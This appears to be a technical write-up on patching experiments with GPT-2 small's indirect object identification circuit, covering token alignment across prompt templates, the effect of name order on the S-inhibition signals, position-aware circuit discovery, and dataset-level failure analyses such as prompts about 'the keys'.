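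The mixture does no harm there, because the pairs differ only at S2 and patching an earlier index cannot affect the result. It would matter if the corrupted prompts had three new names. Suppose patching S1+1 recovered 0.2 of the logit difference in every prompt, and patching the neighbouring tokens recovered nothing. The heatmap would show 0.1 at both index 3 and index 5, which looks like two weak effects at different places. Plotting the two name orders separately avoids this, as does grouping the results by role before averaging.

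### Averaging activations within a template

Mixing templates makes the problem worse because templates differ in more than name order. The table shows the token position of each role in four of the original templates, all in BABA order, with the start-of-text marker at index 0.

| Template | S1 | IO | S2 | END | S1 to S2 | S2 to END |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After … went to the [PLACE], … gave a [OBJECT] to | 2 | 4 | 10 | 14 | 8 | 4 |
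| Then, … went to the [PLACE]. … gave a [OBJECT] to | 3 | 5 | 11 | 15 | 8 | 4 |
| While … were commuting to the [PLACE], … gave a [OBJECT] to | 2 | 4 | 11 | 15 | 9 | 4 |
| Then, … had a long argument. Afterwards … said to | 3 | 5 | 12 | 14 | 9 | 2 |

Averaging over all four templates at index 10 would mix S2 from the first template with a comma from the third and full stops from the other two. At index 11 it would mix "gave", "Afterwards" and S2 from two templates, and at index 14 it would mix END with the object.

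Wang and colleagues average activations within each template so that a knockout removes a head's information about the names but keeps the grammatical information at each position. Averaging across templates would remove both. If the logit difference then fell, the cause could be the missing information about the names or an activation that fits no position in the sentence.

"The same template" could cover both name orders of a wording or only one. Wang and colleagues' appendix describes the ABBA versions as further templates, which suggests 30 separate groups. Muhia's documentation for his collection of IOI sentences, *ioi* (2022), also lists the two orders separately.

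Grouping prompts by ABBA or BABA order matters for an average over p_IOI, because pooling the orders would mix S1 with the IO. It hardly matters for p_ABC, where the two orders are equivalent and their averages differ only by sampling noise. When reusing published code for a p_IOI average, printing the group labels of an ABBA prompt and a BABA prompt with the same wording shows whether the code separates the orders.

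Small groups are also a problem, because each average still contains a good deal of information about the particular names in its prompts. If a reference set of 100 prompts covers 30 groups, for example, each average comes from only about three prompts. Pooling the two orders of p_ABC doubles the number of prompts per average with no drawback.

### Handling prompts with different layouts

The notebook recommends choosing prompts with the same number of tokens, if necessary by adding a filler such as "The" or a newline at the start. A newline before the "After" template raises every role's index by one, which aligns it exactly with the "Then, … went to" template. "The" would make the prompt ungrammatical ("The After John and Mary went"). No filler at the start can align either template with the "commuting" template, where S1 and S2 are nine tokens apart instead of eight. Prompts of equal length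 can still be misaligned. The "commuting" and "Then, … went to" templates both have 16 tokens, but S1 is at index 2 in one and index 3 in the other.

Some evidence suggests that filler at the start of a prompt doesn't change the mechanism. Wang and colleagues patched in the outputs of the S-inhibition heads from sentences with longer openings but the same distance between S1 and S2. The logit difference was 3.56 before the patch and 3.57 after it. These heads apparently pass on S1's position relative to S2 rather than its absolute index. Filler between the two names and S2 would change that distance, so it is riskier.

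Left padding adds dummy tokens to the start of the shorter prompts in a batch until all have the same length, so END is always at the last index. With right padding, the last index of a shorter prompt holds a dummy token, and a logit difference read there is meaningless. When its tokenizer is set to pad on the left, TransformerLens adjusts the position vectors and the attention mask so that the dummy tokens do not count as part of the prompt.

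Left padding reliably aligns only the end of the sentence. S2 is four tokens before END in three of the templates above, but two before it in the template about an argument. S1 is 11, 12 or 13 tokens before END. Padding also shifts the token indices in the shorter prompts, so a script must find the names after padding.

Adding a start-of-text marker to a prompt shifts every token index by one. The notebook adds the marker, although GPT-2 was trained without it, because the model treats the first token of any prompt unusually and often behaves more stably if that token is not a real word. The marker can also be left out, as long as every step leaves it out. If a script finds S2 at index 9 in a prompt without the marker and then runs the model with it, index 9 is the comma. The experiment then patches the comma instead of S2 in every prompt, without raising an error.

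A script can look up positions by role if it stores the indices of IO, S1, S1+1, S2 and END for each prompt. Wang and colleagues specify their circuit by these five roles. An instruction to replace a head's output at S2 then applies to index 10 in the "After" template and index 12 in the template about an argument. This method works for all 15 templates, and it takes little extra work for IOI because the code that generates each prompt already has the position of each name.

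Aligning positions by role does not remove every difference between prompts. S1+1 is "and" in BABA prompts but a verb in most ABBA prompts, so averaging by role mixes parts of speech unless the two orders are averaged separately. A copied activation may also encode a distance that is wrong for its new prompt. In the pair above, the token eight positions before S2 is S1 in the original prompt but the IO in the swapped one.

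The choice of roles can also leave out relevant positions. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) tested whether the 2022 circuit reproduces GPT-2 small's mistakes as well as its correct answers. They began with the same five roles and the start of the prompt, then widened the search to 25 position rules. With 144 heads, this gives 3,600 combinations of head and position rule, and 3,574 of these were not already in the circuit. Adding 63 of them raised the share of the model's mistakes that the circuit reproduced from 14.2% to 75.1% on new prompts, while agreement on correct answers fell by 0.41 percentage points. Some of the improvement may come from extra heads at the old positions, so the result does not show how much the new positions contribute.

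The notebook patches the output of each head at every position at once, which takes 144 runs instead of 144 × 15 = 2,160. This avoids choosing a position, but the code still copies each index to the same index in the other prompt, so the two prompts need the same alignment as before. The results also no longer show at which position each head acts.

To recover some of that detail, the notebook separately patches each head's attention pattern, which determines how much the head takes from each position, and its value vectors, which contain the information available at each position. Heads 3.0, 5.5 and 6.9 matter because of their attention patterns, and heads 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10 because of their value vectors. This fits the 2022 account of the duplicate token, induction and S-inhibition heads. An attention pattern has a row and a column for every position, so patching it between badly aligned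 prompts would make a head attend to the wrong words.

### Position-aware circuit discovery

Haklay and colleagues extend lookup by role to an automatic search for circuits. They start from edge attribution patching, which estimates the effect of patching each connection between two components without running every patch. If z is the activation that the first component sends, the estimate is

effect ≈ (z from the corrupted prompt − z from the clean prompt) · gradient

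where the gradient measures how strongly the logit difference responds to a small change in the second component's input. The estimate saves a great deal of computation. If every position counts separately, an average IOI prompt has about 590,000 connections in GPT-2 small and about 25.7 million in Llama-3-8B.

The method usually adds up each connection's scores over all positions. This lets positive and negative effects cancel, and it favours a connection with small effects at many positions over one with a large effect at a single position. Haklay and colleagues measured the second problem on IOI in GPT-2 small. They ranked connections by their total absolute effect and then by their largest effect at any one position. The top 1% of connections differed by 17.5% between the two rankings, compared with 3.6% when the same method ranked them on different samples.

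Their method keeps the positions separate and adds connections between them. When a head at END reads from S2, the method gives separate scores to the query at END, the key at S2 and the value at S2. The query determines what the head looks for, the key determines how well S2 matches, and the value is what the head copies. For IOI, these scores can show whether a head depends on finding S2 or on the information stored there.

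**The IOI schema.** Haklay and colleagues call the full set of labels for a prompt's spans a schema. Their schema for the ABBA order extends Wang and colleagues' five roles to cover the whole sentence:

| Span | Example |
|---|---|
| Prefix | When |
| IO | Mary |
| and | and |
| S1 | John |
| S1+1 | went |
| Action 1 | to the store, |
| S2 | John |
| Action 2 | gave a drink |
| to | to |

The search sums the scores within each pair of spans, then averages the sums over prompts. When it tests the resulting circuit on a new prompt, it converts each pair of spans back into that prompt's tokens. Haklay and colleagues' separate schema for BABA prompts labels both "and" and "went" as S1+1, but only "and" immediately follows S1 in that order, so the label on "went" needs correcting before the schema is reused.

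**The test.** Haklay and colleagues used 500 prompts to find each circuit and another 500 to evaluate it. The corrupted prompts had three unrelated names. They kept only prompts that the model answered correctly:

| Model | ABBA accuracy | BABA accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 92.5% | 87.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 71.7% | 73.4% |

The circuits therefore describe successful predictions, and for Llama the selection removes more than a quarter of the prompts.

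They then measured how often the circuit's most probable next token matched the full model's. In both models, the position-aware circuits reached high agreement at much smaller sizes than circuits that ignored position. Part of this advantage follows from how the circuits are built, because a circuit that ignores position must include a connection at every position or leave it out entirely. Position-aware circuits still help someone trying to understand the result, since a connection from S1 to S2 is more informative than the same connection everywhere in the sentence.

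Haklay and colleagues also had a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, design schemas and apply them to the prompts. In one variant, they told it which tokens the studied model was most sensitive to, according to the gradient at each input token. For GPT-2 small, the circuits from this variant were about as faithful as those from the human-written schema.

The automatic labelling was not fully reliable. In the best of three attempts for each setting on GPT-2 small, between 92.4% and 98.7% of the prompts received a valid set of spans, meaning that every token had one label and the labels were in the right order. The labels matched those a person assigned using the same schema for 87% to 92% of the spans. For ABBA prompts without the information about sensitive tokens, the share of prompts with valid spans ranged from 48.1% to 92.4% across the three attempts. Template code can supply IOI labels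 without these errors, so automatic labelling is more useful for text that does not come from templates.

In Llama-3-8B, the automatic schemas did slightly better than the human one in the main comparison. Haklay and colleagues suggest that roles worked out for GPT-2 small may not suit a different model, but this is weak evidence because the schemas differed little in their repeated trials. Mamba, a language model that processes text recurrently instead of with attention heads, is a clearer example. *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification Circuit in Mamba*, which also used a positional form of edge attribution patching, found evidence that layer 39 shifts names one position forward. After that shift, a researcher who patched only the name's own position could miss the information, and would also need a label for the next token.

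### Checks before patching

A few checks catch most alignment errors before they produce a plausible heatmap.

You can check the alignment by printing the tokens with their indices and roles. One prompt from each template in each name order is enough if all the inserted words are one token long. Printing only the first prompt in the notebook's batch would miss the change of name order in the second.

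Prompt lengths have to be compared before batching, because padding gives every row of a batch the same length and a later comparison would always pass. A length mismatch doesn't always raise an error either. Copying a head's output at all positions fails if the two prompts have different lengths, but copying it at a single index runs without error whenever both prompts have that index.

**List the indices at which the pair differs.** For the original and swapped prompts above, the last two checks take a few lines of code:

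```python
clean = model.to_tokens(clean_prompt)[0]
corrupted = model.to_tokens(corrupted_prompt)[0]
assert len(clean) == len(corrupted)
changed = [i for i in range(len(clean))
           if clean[i] != corrupted[i]]
assert changed == [2, 4]
```

For a partner that changes only S2, the list should be `[10]`, and for one with three new names it should be `[2, 4, 10]`. A long run of differences usually means that one word has an extra token, which shifts everything after it.

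*CircuitKIT* (2026), a toolkit for finding and evaluating circuits, automates some of this. It aligns the lengths of clean and corrupted prompts because its search methods require the same number of tokens and the same target position in both. It also grades a dataset green, yellow or red before starting a compute-heavy search. But the swapped prompt above has the same length and END position as the original even though S1 has moved, so matching these two properties does not replace checking the printed roles.

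One way to check the patching code is to repeat the sweep over layers and positions with the same prompt as both source and target. The recovery score is undefined in this case, but the logits should stay the same apart from rounding error. A larger change points to a mistake in the code, such as reading one layer and writing to another, or leaving an earlier patch switched on.

This last check cannot detect misalignment between two prompts, because every index matches itself. A pair of prompts with a known patching result can test more of the setup. When the prompts differ only at S2, patching any index from 0 to 9 must give a recovery of 0, and patching the residual stream at index 10 before the first layer must give a recovery of 1. If the 1 appears at index 9 or 11, the code and the labels use different starting indices.

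## What the order of the two names changes inside GPT-2 small

Swapping the first two names in an IOI prompt doesn't change the answer, which is "Mary" for both "When John and Mary went to the shops, John gave the bag to" (BABA) and "When Mary and John went to the shops, John gave the bag to" (ABBA). But inside GPT-2 small, the swap reverses the stronger of the two signals that the S-inhibition heads pass to the name movers. Wang and colleagues found this by patching those heads' outputs between prompts.

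### Separating the two signals

The token signal makes the name movers attend less to "John" wherever it appears, while the position signal makes them attend less to the place where the repeated name first appeared, whichever name is there. In an ordinary IOI prompt, both signals make "Mary" the more likely answer, so the model's normal output isn't enough to tell how much each contributes.

To separate the two, Wang and colleagues used the six datasets described earlier. They copied the outputs of all four S-inhibition heads from each dataset into runs on the original prompts, and let the later layers compute as usual. The table gives the average logit difference between the IO and the subject of the original prompt in every case.

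| Token signal | Original position signal | Inverted position signal |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Random | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Inverted | 1.77 | −3.16 |

The −0.99 comes from swapping the first two names. Suppose the BABA prompt above supplies the heads' outputs and the ABBA prompt receives them. The copied outputs steer attention away from "John" and away from the first name, but in the receiving prompt the first name is "Mary". The two signals conflict, and on average the position signal has the larger effect, so the model ranks "John" above "Mary", even though "Mary" is the right answer to both prompts.

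This swap tests position alone because John is the repeated name in both prompts. Changing S2 from "John" to "Mary" tests both the token and position signals, because the repeated name is now Mary, which first appeared in the other position. The logit difference falls to −3.16, almost the reverse of the baseline. Exchanging the two names everywhere, so that "John and Mary … John" becomes "Mary and John … Mary", inverts only the token signal and lowers the logit difference less, to 1.77.

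Wang and colleagues summarise the table with a simple formula:

logit difference ≈ 2.31 × position + 0.99 × token

In the formula, position is 1 for the original signal and −1 for the inverted one, and token is 1, 0 or −1 for original, random or inverted. The mean error is 7% of the baseline. The two effects are roughly additive, since inverting the position signal lowers the logit difference by 4.54, 4.41 and 4.93 in the three rows. But the formula's predictions are too low in all six cells, by 0.28 on average, and adding a constant of 0.28 would cut the mean error to about 3%. This constant may come from information that reaches the name movers without passing through the four patched heads, and so still favours the correct name.

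Mueller and colleagues use the same two signals in MIB's causal model of the task. They define the logit difference as the subject's logit minus the IO's, the reverse of Wang and colleagues' definition, so comparing the two papers' numbers requires reversing the sign of one set.

The six averages pool both name orders, so they don't show whether patching from BABA into ABBA has the same effect as patching from ABBA into BABA.

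### What "position" refers to

The S-inhibition heads attend mainly to S2, so they must get the position of S1 from other heads. Wang and colleagues patched the duplicate token and induction heads from prompts with altered position signals. This reduced the logit difference by at least 88% as much as patching the S-inhibition heads did. When they patched the same heads from prompts with a different repeated name in the same position, the logit difference fell by less than 8% as much. The duplicate token and induction heads therefore supply most of the position signal but little of the token signal. The S-inhibition heads may read the name directly at S2.

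The earlier test with longer openings showed that the signal does not depend on the absolute token index. Wang and colleagues expected it to encode mainly the distance between S1 and S2, but left its exact content open. Their experiments can't settle this because swapping the names changes three things at once, and a longer opening changes none of them. The swap moves S1 two tokens closer to S2, makes the repeated name second instead of first, and places that name after "and" instead of before it.

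Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, concluded that GPT-2 small tracks whether the repeated name comes before or after "and". They based this on features found in the model's attention layers by sparse autoencoders, which are small networks that rewrite a model's activations as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at a time. When they corrupted activations but preserved this relation, 93% of the logit difference remained.

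The original templates allow a direct comparison between this explanation and distance:

- After John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to
- Friends Mary and John found a drink at the store. John gave it to

S1 is eight tokens before S2 in both prompts, but it comes before "and" in the "After" prompt and after "and" in the "Friends" prompt. A researcher could copy the S-inhibition heads' outputs at END from the "Friends" prompt into the "After" prompt. If the heads pass on the distance between S1 and S2, the logit difference should stay near its usual value. If they pass on whether S1 comes before or after "and", it should fall to around −1, as it does after an ordinary swap. This test would not separate position relative to "and" from the order of the names, because "and" joins the names in every original template. Separating them would require sentences such as "John met Mary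 at the store".

### The same heads with different features

Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*, also used sparse autoencoders, and compared the two orders directly. They traced which features contributed to the answer "Mary" in a BABA prompt and in its ABBA counterpart. The model used the same main heads for both prompts, but the features differed. Seven of the ten heads they list also belong to the 2022 circuit.

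In the BABA prompt, "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", the process is roughly as follows:

1. "Mary" comes straight after "and", which activates what Ge and colleagues call a consecutive entity feature.
2. At S2, the induction heads match "John" with S1 and pick up information from the next token, "and".
3. At END, that information directs the name movers to the consecutive entity, and they copy "Mary".

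Step 1 cannot happen in the ABBA prompt because "Mary" comes before "and", and GPT-2 cannot use later tokens when it processes a name. Instead, "Mary" activates a centred entity feature, which marks the first occurrence of a name or object that seems important. The token after S1 is now "went", which carries the information that an "A and B" pair came before it. The induction heads bring this information to S2, and it eventually directs the name movers to the centred entity.

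The consecutive entity feature in one route identifies a name by its place in the pair, while the centred entity feature in the other marks only that the name seems important. Ge and colleagues note that an earlier centred entity could be another possible answer. If their account is right, adding a prominent person before the pair should disrupt the model more on ABBA prompts than on BABA prompts, which would be easy to test.

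The evidence is thin because it comes from two sentences about the same two people, and Ge and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis may not extend to other inputs. Their appendix lists several features with the same role in both circuits, including those for "John", "and" and the token after "John", so they overstate the contrast when they describe the circuits as made of completely different features. Their method calculates each feature's contribution without removing the feature and rerunning the model, so the proposed routes still need a patching test. However, the role they give to "and" fits Kissane and colleagues' result.

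### Patching position along one direction

The name movers may receive the order of the names in a simple form, however the model works it out. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, tested whether a single direction in the residual stream at END carries the position signal. They call the two orders ABB and BAB, leaving out the final name. Each pair of prompts differs only in the order of the first two names.

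Patching along a direction v changes only that part of an activation:

patched = original + (p_source − p_original) × v

Here v has length 1, and p is the size of an activation's component along v. Makelov and colleagues found v with distributed alignment search, which adjusts a direction by gradient descent until patching along it has the desired effect. They optimized v to raise the logit difference when the paired prompts had the same name order and to lower it when the orders were opposite. For comparison, they also calculated the direction that most strongly shifts the name movers' attention from one name to the other.

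The usual recovery score is unreliable for pairs with the same right answer, so Makelov and colleagues instead measured the decrease relative to the original score:

decrease = 1 − patched / original

A decrease of 0% means no effect, 100% means the model gives both names equal probability, and anything higher means it gives the subject the higher probability. On this scale, the fall from 3.55 to −0.99 that Wang and colleagues report is a decrease of 128%.

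| Patched activation at END | Average decrease | Predictions flipped to the subject |
|---|---|---|
| Whole residual stream after layer 8 | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Residual-stream direction found by search | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Residual-stream direction from the name movers' attention | 111.5% | 45.1% |
| Whole hidden activation of the layer 8 MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| MLP direction found by search | 46.7% | 4.2% |

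One direction in a 768-dimensional space is enough to reverse the model's choice on about three quarters of the prompts. Makelov and colleagues tested it on names, objects, places and templates not used in the search, so it is not specific to a few sentences. However, they found that overfitting became a concern when the search used only a few names.

This result is compatible with the different features that Ge and colleagues found. GPT-2 small could compute the order of the names in two ways and still write it along the same direction at END, with one value for ABBA and another for BABA.

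The MLP rows show that searching for a direction can give misleading results. Patching one direction in the MLP's hidden layer removes almost half of the logit difference, but patching the whole hidden layer slightly increases it. The hidden layer has 3,072 dimensions and its output has only 768, so at least 2,304 dimensions have no effect on the output. The direction found by the search is the sum of two parts. The first varies with name order but doesn't affect the output, while the second can affect the output but normally varies little. Patching along their sum uses the variation in the first part to change the second, which creates a position signal that the MLP does not normally produce.

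When Makelov and colleagues removed the ineffective part, the decrease fell from 46.7% to 13.5%. They also removed the part of the residual-stream direction that the name movers' queries cannot read, and the decrease remained at 127.5%. This is good evidence that the name movers normally use this direction.

### The eight notebook scores by order

The overall average of 3.55 in the TransformerLens notebook combines two name orders that give different results, and the difference varies widely from one pair of names to the next.

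| Names, in opening order | BABA score (answer) | ABBA score (answer) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| John and Mary | 3.34 (Mary) | 3.20 (John) | 0.14 |
| Tom and James | 3.80 (James) | 2.71 (Tom) | 1.09 |
| Dan and Sid | 5.28 (Sid) | 1.72 (Dan) | 3.56 |
| Martin and Amy | 5.77 (Amy) | 2.60 (Martin) | 3.17 |
| Average | 4.55 | 2.56 | 1.99 |

BABA scores higher for every pair of names, but the answer changes along with the order, so both the order and any preference for one name affect each gap. An order effect of fixed size could not produce gaps as different as 0.14 and 3.56, so the particular names or sentences must matter too.

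The order effect may be large for John and Mary even though the gap is small. The model's built-in advantage of about 1 for "John" lowers the BABA score by 1 and raises the ABBA score by 1. Correcting for this would widen the gap to about 2.1. This is only a rough estimate, because the model may also prefer one of the names for other reasons.

Haklay and colleagues found GPT-2 small more accurate on ABBA prompts, so the eight scores don't show that BABA is easier in general. Accuracy and logit difference measure different things, but the contrast is a reason not to generalise from four pairs of names.

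### Four prompts for each pair of names

To separate the effect of name order from name preference, a dataset needs prompts in both opening orders, with each name repeated once in each order. For Dan and Sid, this requires adding two prompts to the notebook's two. The last two columns show the scores expected if only one explanation were true.

| Label | Names in the prompt | Order | Answer | Only order matters | Only name preference matters |
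|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| d1 | Dan and Sid … Dan | BABA | Sid | 5.28 | 5.28 |
| d2 | Dan and Sid … Sid | ABBA | Dan | 1.72 | 1.72 |
| d3 | Sid and Dan … Dan | ABBA | Sid | 1.72 | 5.28 |
| d4 | Sid and Dan … Sid | BABA | Dan | 5.28 | 1.72 |

The notebook contains only d1 and d2, for which both explanations give the same scores. With all four, the two effects are:

order effect = (d1 + d4 − d2 − d3) / 2

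preference for Sid = (d1 + d3 − d2 − d4) / 2

The order effect is the average BABA score minus the average ABBA score. The preference is the average score when the answer is "Sid" minus the average when it is "Dan". If the two effects are additive, prompts that open with Dan should have the same average score as those that open with Sid. A large difference between those averages would mean the effect of order depends on which name is the answer.

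The same four prompts also provide every pairing needed to study the two signals. With d1 as the original prompt, patching the S-inhibition heads from each of the others does the following:

| Source | Signals inverted | Wang and colleagues' average after patching |
|---|---|---|
| d2 | position and token | −3.16 |
| d3 | position | −0.99 |
| d4 | token | 1.77 |

Using each prompt as the original in turn gives 12 patches per pair of names. Grouping these by the name order in the original prompt would show whether the signals are equally strong in BABA and ABBA, which cannot be determined from Wang and colleagues' pooled averages. For the position-only pairs, Makelov and colleagues' decrease is a safer measure than the recovery score.

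### What a one-order dataset can miss

In a dataset of only BABA prompts, the right answer is always the second name, so a model could score perfectly by always choosing it, without detecting that a name repeats. High accuracy would then be weak evidence that the model performs IOI as researchers usually describe it.

The position signal is also nearly constant in such a dataset, so patching between its prompts can badly understate the role of the S-inhibition heads. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, replacing the names with random ones but keeping their positions lowered the logit difference from 3.55 to 2.45, a loss of less than a third. Inverting the position signal as well lowered it to −1.96. A researcher who patched only between BABA prompts would see the small loss and could conclude that other components are mainly responsible for the behavior.

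Mean ablation has the same weakness if the reference set consists of BABA prompts from p_IOI, because their average still contains the position signal.

Changing S2 turns a BABA prompt into an ABBA prompt, so the corrupted prompts have the other order. But if all the clean prompts are BABA, the experiment shows only what restores the right answer in one direction. If Ge and colleagues are right about the two routes, it would trace the consecutive entity feature but could miss the centred entity feature, which identifies the answer in ABBA prompts. A list of important heads might not show this, because Ge and colleagues found the same main heads in both orders. Muhia's early set of 100,000 sentences, which are all ABBA, would have the opposite gap.

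## Running the model on every name and template

A researcher can look for weak spots in a dataset without patching by running the model on many prompts and examining the individual scores, because weak spots don't show in the average alone. Wang and colleagues found an average logit difference of 3.56 over 100,000 sentences, and the IO's logit was higher than the subject's in 99.3% of them. Nainani and colleagues got almost the same average, 3.484, from only 200 sentences in the same format. But a sample of 200 has only about a 2% chance of including any particular pair of names with a given one as the IO and the other as the subject.

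### All the BABA prompts

*GPT-2 Sometimes Fails at IOI* avoids this problem by enumerating all BABA prompts. GPT-2 small gave the subject a higher logit than the IO in about 125,000 of the 9.3 million prompts, or 1.348%.

To locate the failures, the post splits the prompts by one property at a time, such as whether the subject is Lisa, and compares the average scores of the two groups. Prompts with Lisa as the subject had unusually low scores. The table below splits those prompts again by IO name and shows the worst names. The last column is an estimate that assumes the scores follow a bell curve.

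| IO (subject: Lisa) | Average logit difference | Standard deviation | Estimated failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Katie | 0.018 | 1.19 | 49% |
| Alicia | 0.196 | 1.07 | 43% |
| Michelle | 0.206 | 0.94 | 41% |
| Samantha | 0.232 | 1.11 | 42% |
| Lindsay | 0.276 | 0.94 | 38% |

GPT-2 small performs close to chance on prompts where Lisa gives something to Katie. Prompts with Lisa as the subject score about 1.80 on average across all IO names, which implies a failure rate of about 9% under the same bell-curve assumption. That is seven times the overall rate, but these prompts make up only 1% of the total and account for about 7% of the failures. Dropping Lisa, the clearest weak spot, from the list would therefore leave most of the failures in place.

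The larger GPT-2 models do much better on the same prompts. GPT-2 medium failed on 4,143 of them (0.044%) and GPT-2 large on 5,986 (0.064%). Splitting the prompts by single properties showed nothing interesting in either model, so the trouble with the name Lisa is probably specific to GPT-2 small. The gap of 1,843 prompts between the medium and large models is weak evidence that the medium model is better at the task, because each assignment of two names accounts for nearly 1,000 prompts and a few bad pairs could produce the whole gap.

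### How much each template counts

A failure rate depends on how often each template appears. If a script picks a template at random for each sentence, each of the 15 templates supplies about one fifteenth of the sentences. If it lists every distinct string once, each template appears in proportion to the number of ways to fill its slots. With eight places and eight objects, 13 of the templates would have 64 versions for each assignment of names, while the two about an argument would have only one.

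Suppose the model failed on 10% of the argument sentences and 1% of the others. The two methods would give:

- random templates: (13 × 1% + 2 × 10%) / 15 = 2.2%
- distinct strings: (13 × 64 × 1% + 2 × 10%) / (13 × 64 + 2) = 1.02%

The second method almost completely hides the problem. Muhia's large file of IOI sentences probably has this weakness, because only about 10,000 of its 26 million sentences would be about an argument.

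The enumeration seems to have avoided it by counting each argument sentence 64 times. The post does not explain how it handled these templates, but its numbers offer a clue. For each IO name in the table, it also gives the average score over all the other IO names. How much that average changes from row to row depends on how many other names there are, and the figures fit 97. Adding Lisa and the name in the row makes 99 names, one fewer than Wang and colleagues report. The total would then be:

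99 × 98 × 15 × 8 × 8 = 9,313,920

This agrees with the published failure counts and percentages. Counting the argument sentences once would require 74 combinations of place and object, which is only possible with lists as lopsided as 2 and 37 words. The rougher estimate of 72 combinations came from assuming 100 names and counting the argument sentences once.

If this reconstruction is right, every template has equal weight in the enumeration, as it would on average in a random sample. That leaves name order as the most obvious reason why the enumeration's failure rate is almost twice the 0.7% that Wang and colleagues found. Their sample includes both orders, whereas the enumeration has only BABA. If the two runs were otherwise alike and the sample was evenly split, the failure rate for ABBA would be:

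2 × 0.7% − 1.348% ≈ 0.05%

Because 0.7% is a rounded figure, the true failure rate on ABBA prompts could be as high as about 0.15%, but nearly all of GPT-2 small's failures would still be on BABA prompts. Haklay and colleagues' accuracy figures also suggest this. Differences in setup, such as whether the script adds a start-of-text marker, could explain part of the gap. Running the ABBA half of the prompts would measure the ABBA failure rate directly.

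### Separating name preference from the task

The low score for Lisa and Katie has at least two possible explanations. GPT-2 small may favour the word "Lisa" over "Katie" whatever their roles, or it may struggle to tell the roles of these two names apart. Let t be the part of the score that comes from doing the task and b the model's preference for "Lisa". Then:

- subject Lisa, IO Katie: score = t − b
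- subject Katie, IO Lisa: score = t + b

If t had its usual value of about 3.56, the score of 0.018 would mean that b is about 3.54, and the reversed prompts would score about 7.10. If the reversed prompts also scored near zero, b would be close to zero and the pair itself would be hard for the model. It is easy to check which is true, because the enumeration includes the reversed prompts and its code is public. Both sets of prompts are BABA, and the four-prompt design described earlier would add the ABBA versions.

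Averaging the two scores cancels b and leaves t, as in the TransformerLens notebook. The individual scores still contain the preference, though, and whether a prompt counts as a failure depends on its individual score. Three cases with the same average illustrate this:

| t | b | Scores | Average | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 3 and 3 | 3 | none |
| 3 | 1 | 2 and 4 | 3 | none |
| 3 | 4 | −1 and 7 | 3 | half |

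Swapping roles therefore keeps name preference from affecting the average logit difference, but not the failure rate. The enumeration includes every pair in both roles, and its 1.348% failure rate could still come largely from preferences for particular names. A fair comparison of failure rates between two templates uses the same pairs of names in both. Otherwise, one template could look harder only because it received more pairs with a strong name preference.

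### Two definitions of accuracy

The failure rates so far come from ranked-choice scoring, which compares only the two names. Greedy scoring would also count as failures the prompts where some other word scores higher than the IO. In the notebook's test sentence about a bottle of milk, the model ranks "the" second to "Mary" and slightly ahead of "John".

On a harder prompt, "the" might have a probability of 25%, "Mary" 20% and "John" 2%. The logit difference would be ln(20/2), or 2.3, so the prompt would clearly pass under ranked-choice scoring but fail under greedy scoring. Such cases may be fairly common, since Wang and colleagues found that the IO's average probability was only 49%. Any prompt that passes the greedy test also passes the ranked-choice test, so greedy accuracy can never exceed ranked-choice accuracy.

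This difference explains part of the 79.7% accuracy in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, the May 2026 audit in which GPT-2 small answered 239 of 300 prompts correctly. The audit used greedy scoring, in which the model generated three tokens, choosing the most probable one each time, and succeeded only if the first word was the IO name. The audit describes its result as within the range that Wang and colleagues reported, but they used ranked-choice scoring.

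| Prompts for GPT-2 small | Ranked-choice | Greedy |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, both orders | 99.3% | – |
| Enumeration, BABA only | 98.7% | – |
| Mueller and colleagues, public test set | 99% | 92% |
| 2026 audit, all 300 prompts | – | 79.7% |
| 2026 audit, without "the keys" | – | 92.5% |

The audit's accuracy is 12 percentage points below Mueller and colleagues' greedy score, and most of that gap comes from a single object.

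### The prompts about keys

The audit built its prompts from 29 names, eight places, eight objects and four templates. When the object was "the keys", GPT-2 small failed on 42 of 45 prompts. With the other seven objects, it failed on 19 of 255, and none of the seven had a failure rate above 16.2%. The effect persisted when the audit generated new prompts with other random seeds. Across five sets of 300 prompts, the failure rate for "the keys" ranged from 75.0% to 93.3%, and overall accuracy ranged from 79.7% (the headline figure) to 85.7%.

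A likely explanation is that "gave the keys to" often continues with "the", as in "the keys to the car". GPT-2 small could then rank "the" first while still ranking the IO well above the subject. If so, the model is failing to predict a name on these prompts, a kind of error that the logit difference excludes by design. Comparing the two names' logits on the 45 prompts would test this, as would counting how many of the 42 wrong answers in the audit's released predictions are "the".

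The audit began with a different explanation, based on a sparse autoencoder trained on the residual stream just before layer 8. Of its 24,576 features, the one that best separated failures from successes was labeled "cryptographic keys". This suggested that the model was representing "keys" in the wrong sense, which disrupted its choice of name. But the feature was active on 42 failed prompts and three successful ones, the same split as among the 45 prompts about keys, so it may simply detect the word "keys".

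Three further tests undermined the idea that this feature caused the failures:

- Removing the feature from the residual stream left two of the 45 prompts correct instead of three.
- A classifier using the raw residual stream predicted failure as well as one using the 100 most informative features.
- The feature ranked first in only one of the five sets of prompts.

The causal test does not show whether several features act together or the cause lies in an earlier layer. For dataset design, the audit recommends reporting results for each object separately, which would have exposed the problem immediately and works even when the cause is unknown. The audit also says its eight objects come from Wang and colleagues' lists, but "the keys" does not fit the original templates, which would produce "gave a keys to".

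The audit found no significant difference between templates, and each template's accuracy was within four points of the overall rate. But 300 prompts divided among four templates leave about 75 each, and with so few, chance alone can easily move an accuracy near 80% by four or five points. The sample was also too small to find a weak pair of names, because 29 names can fill the two roles in 812 ways and most of those assignments never appeared.

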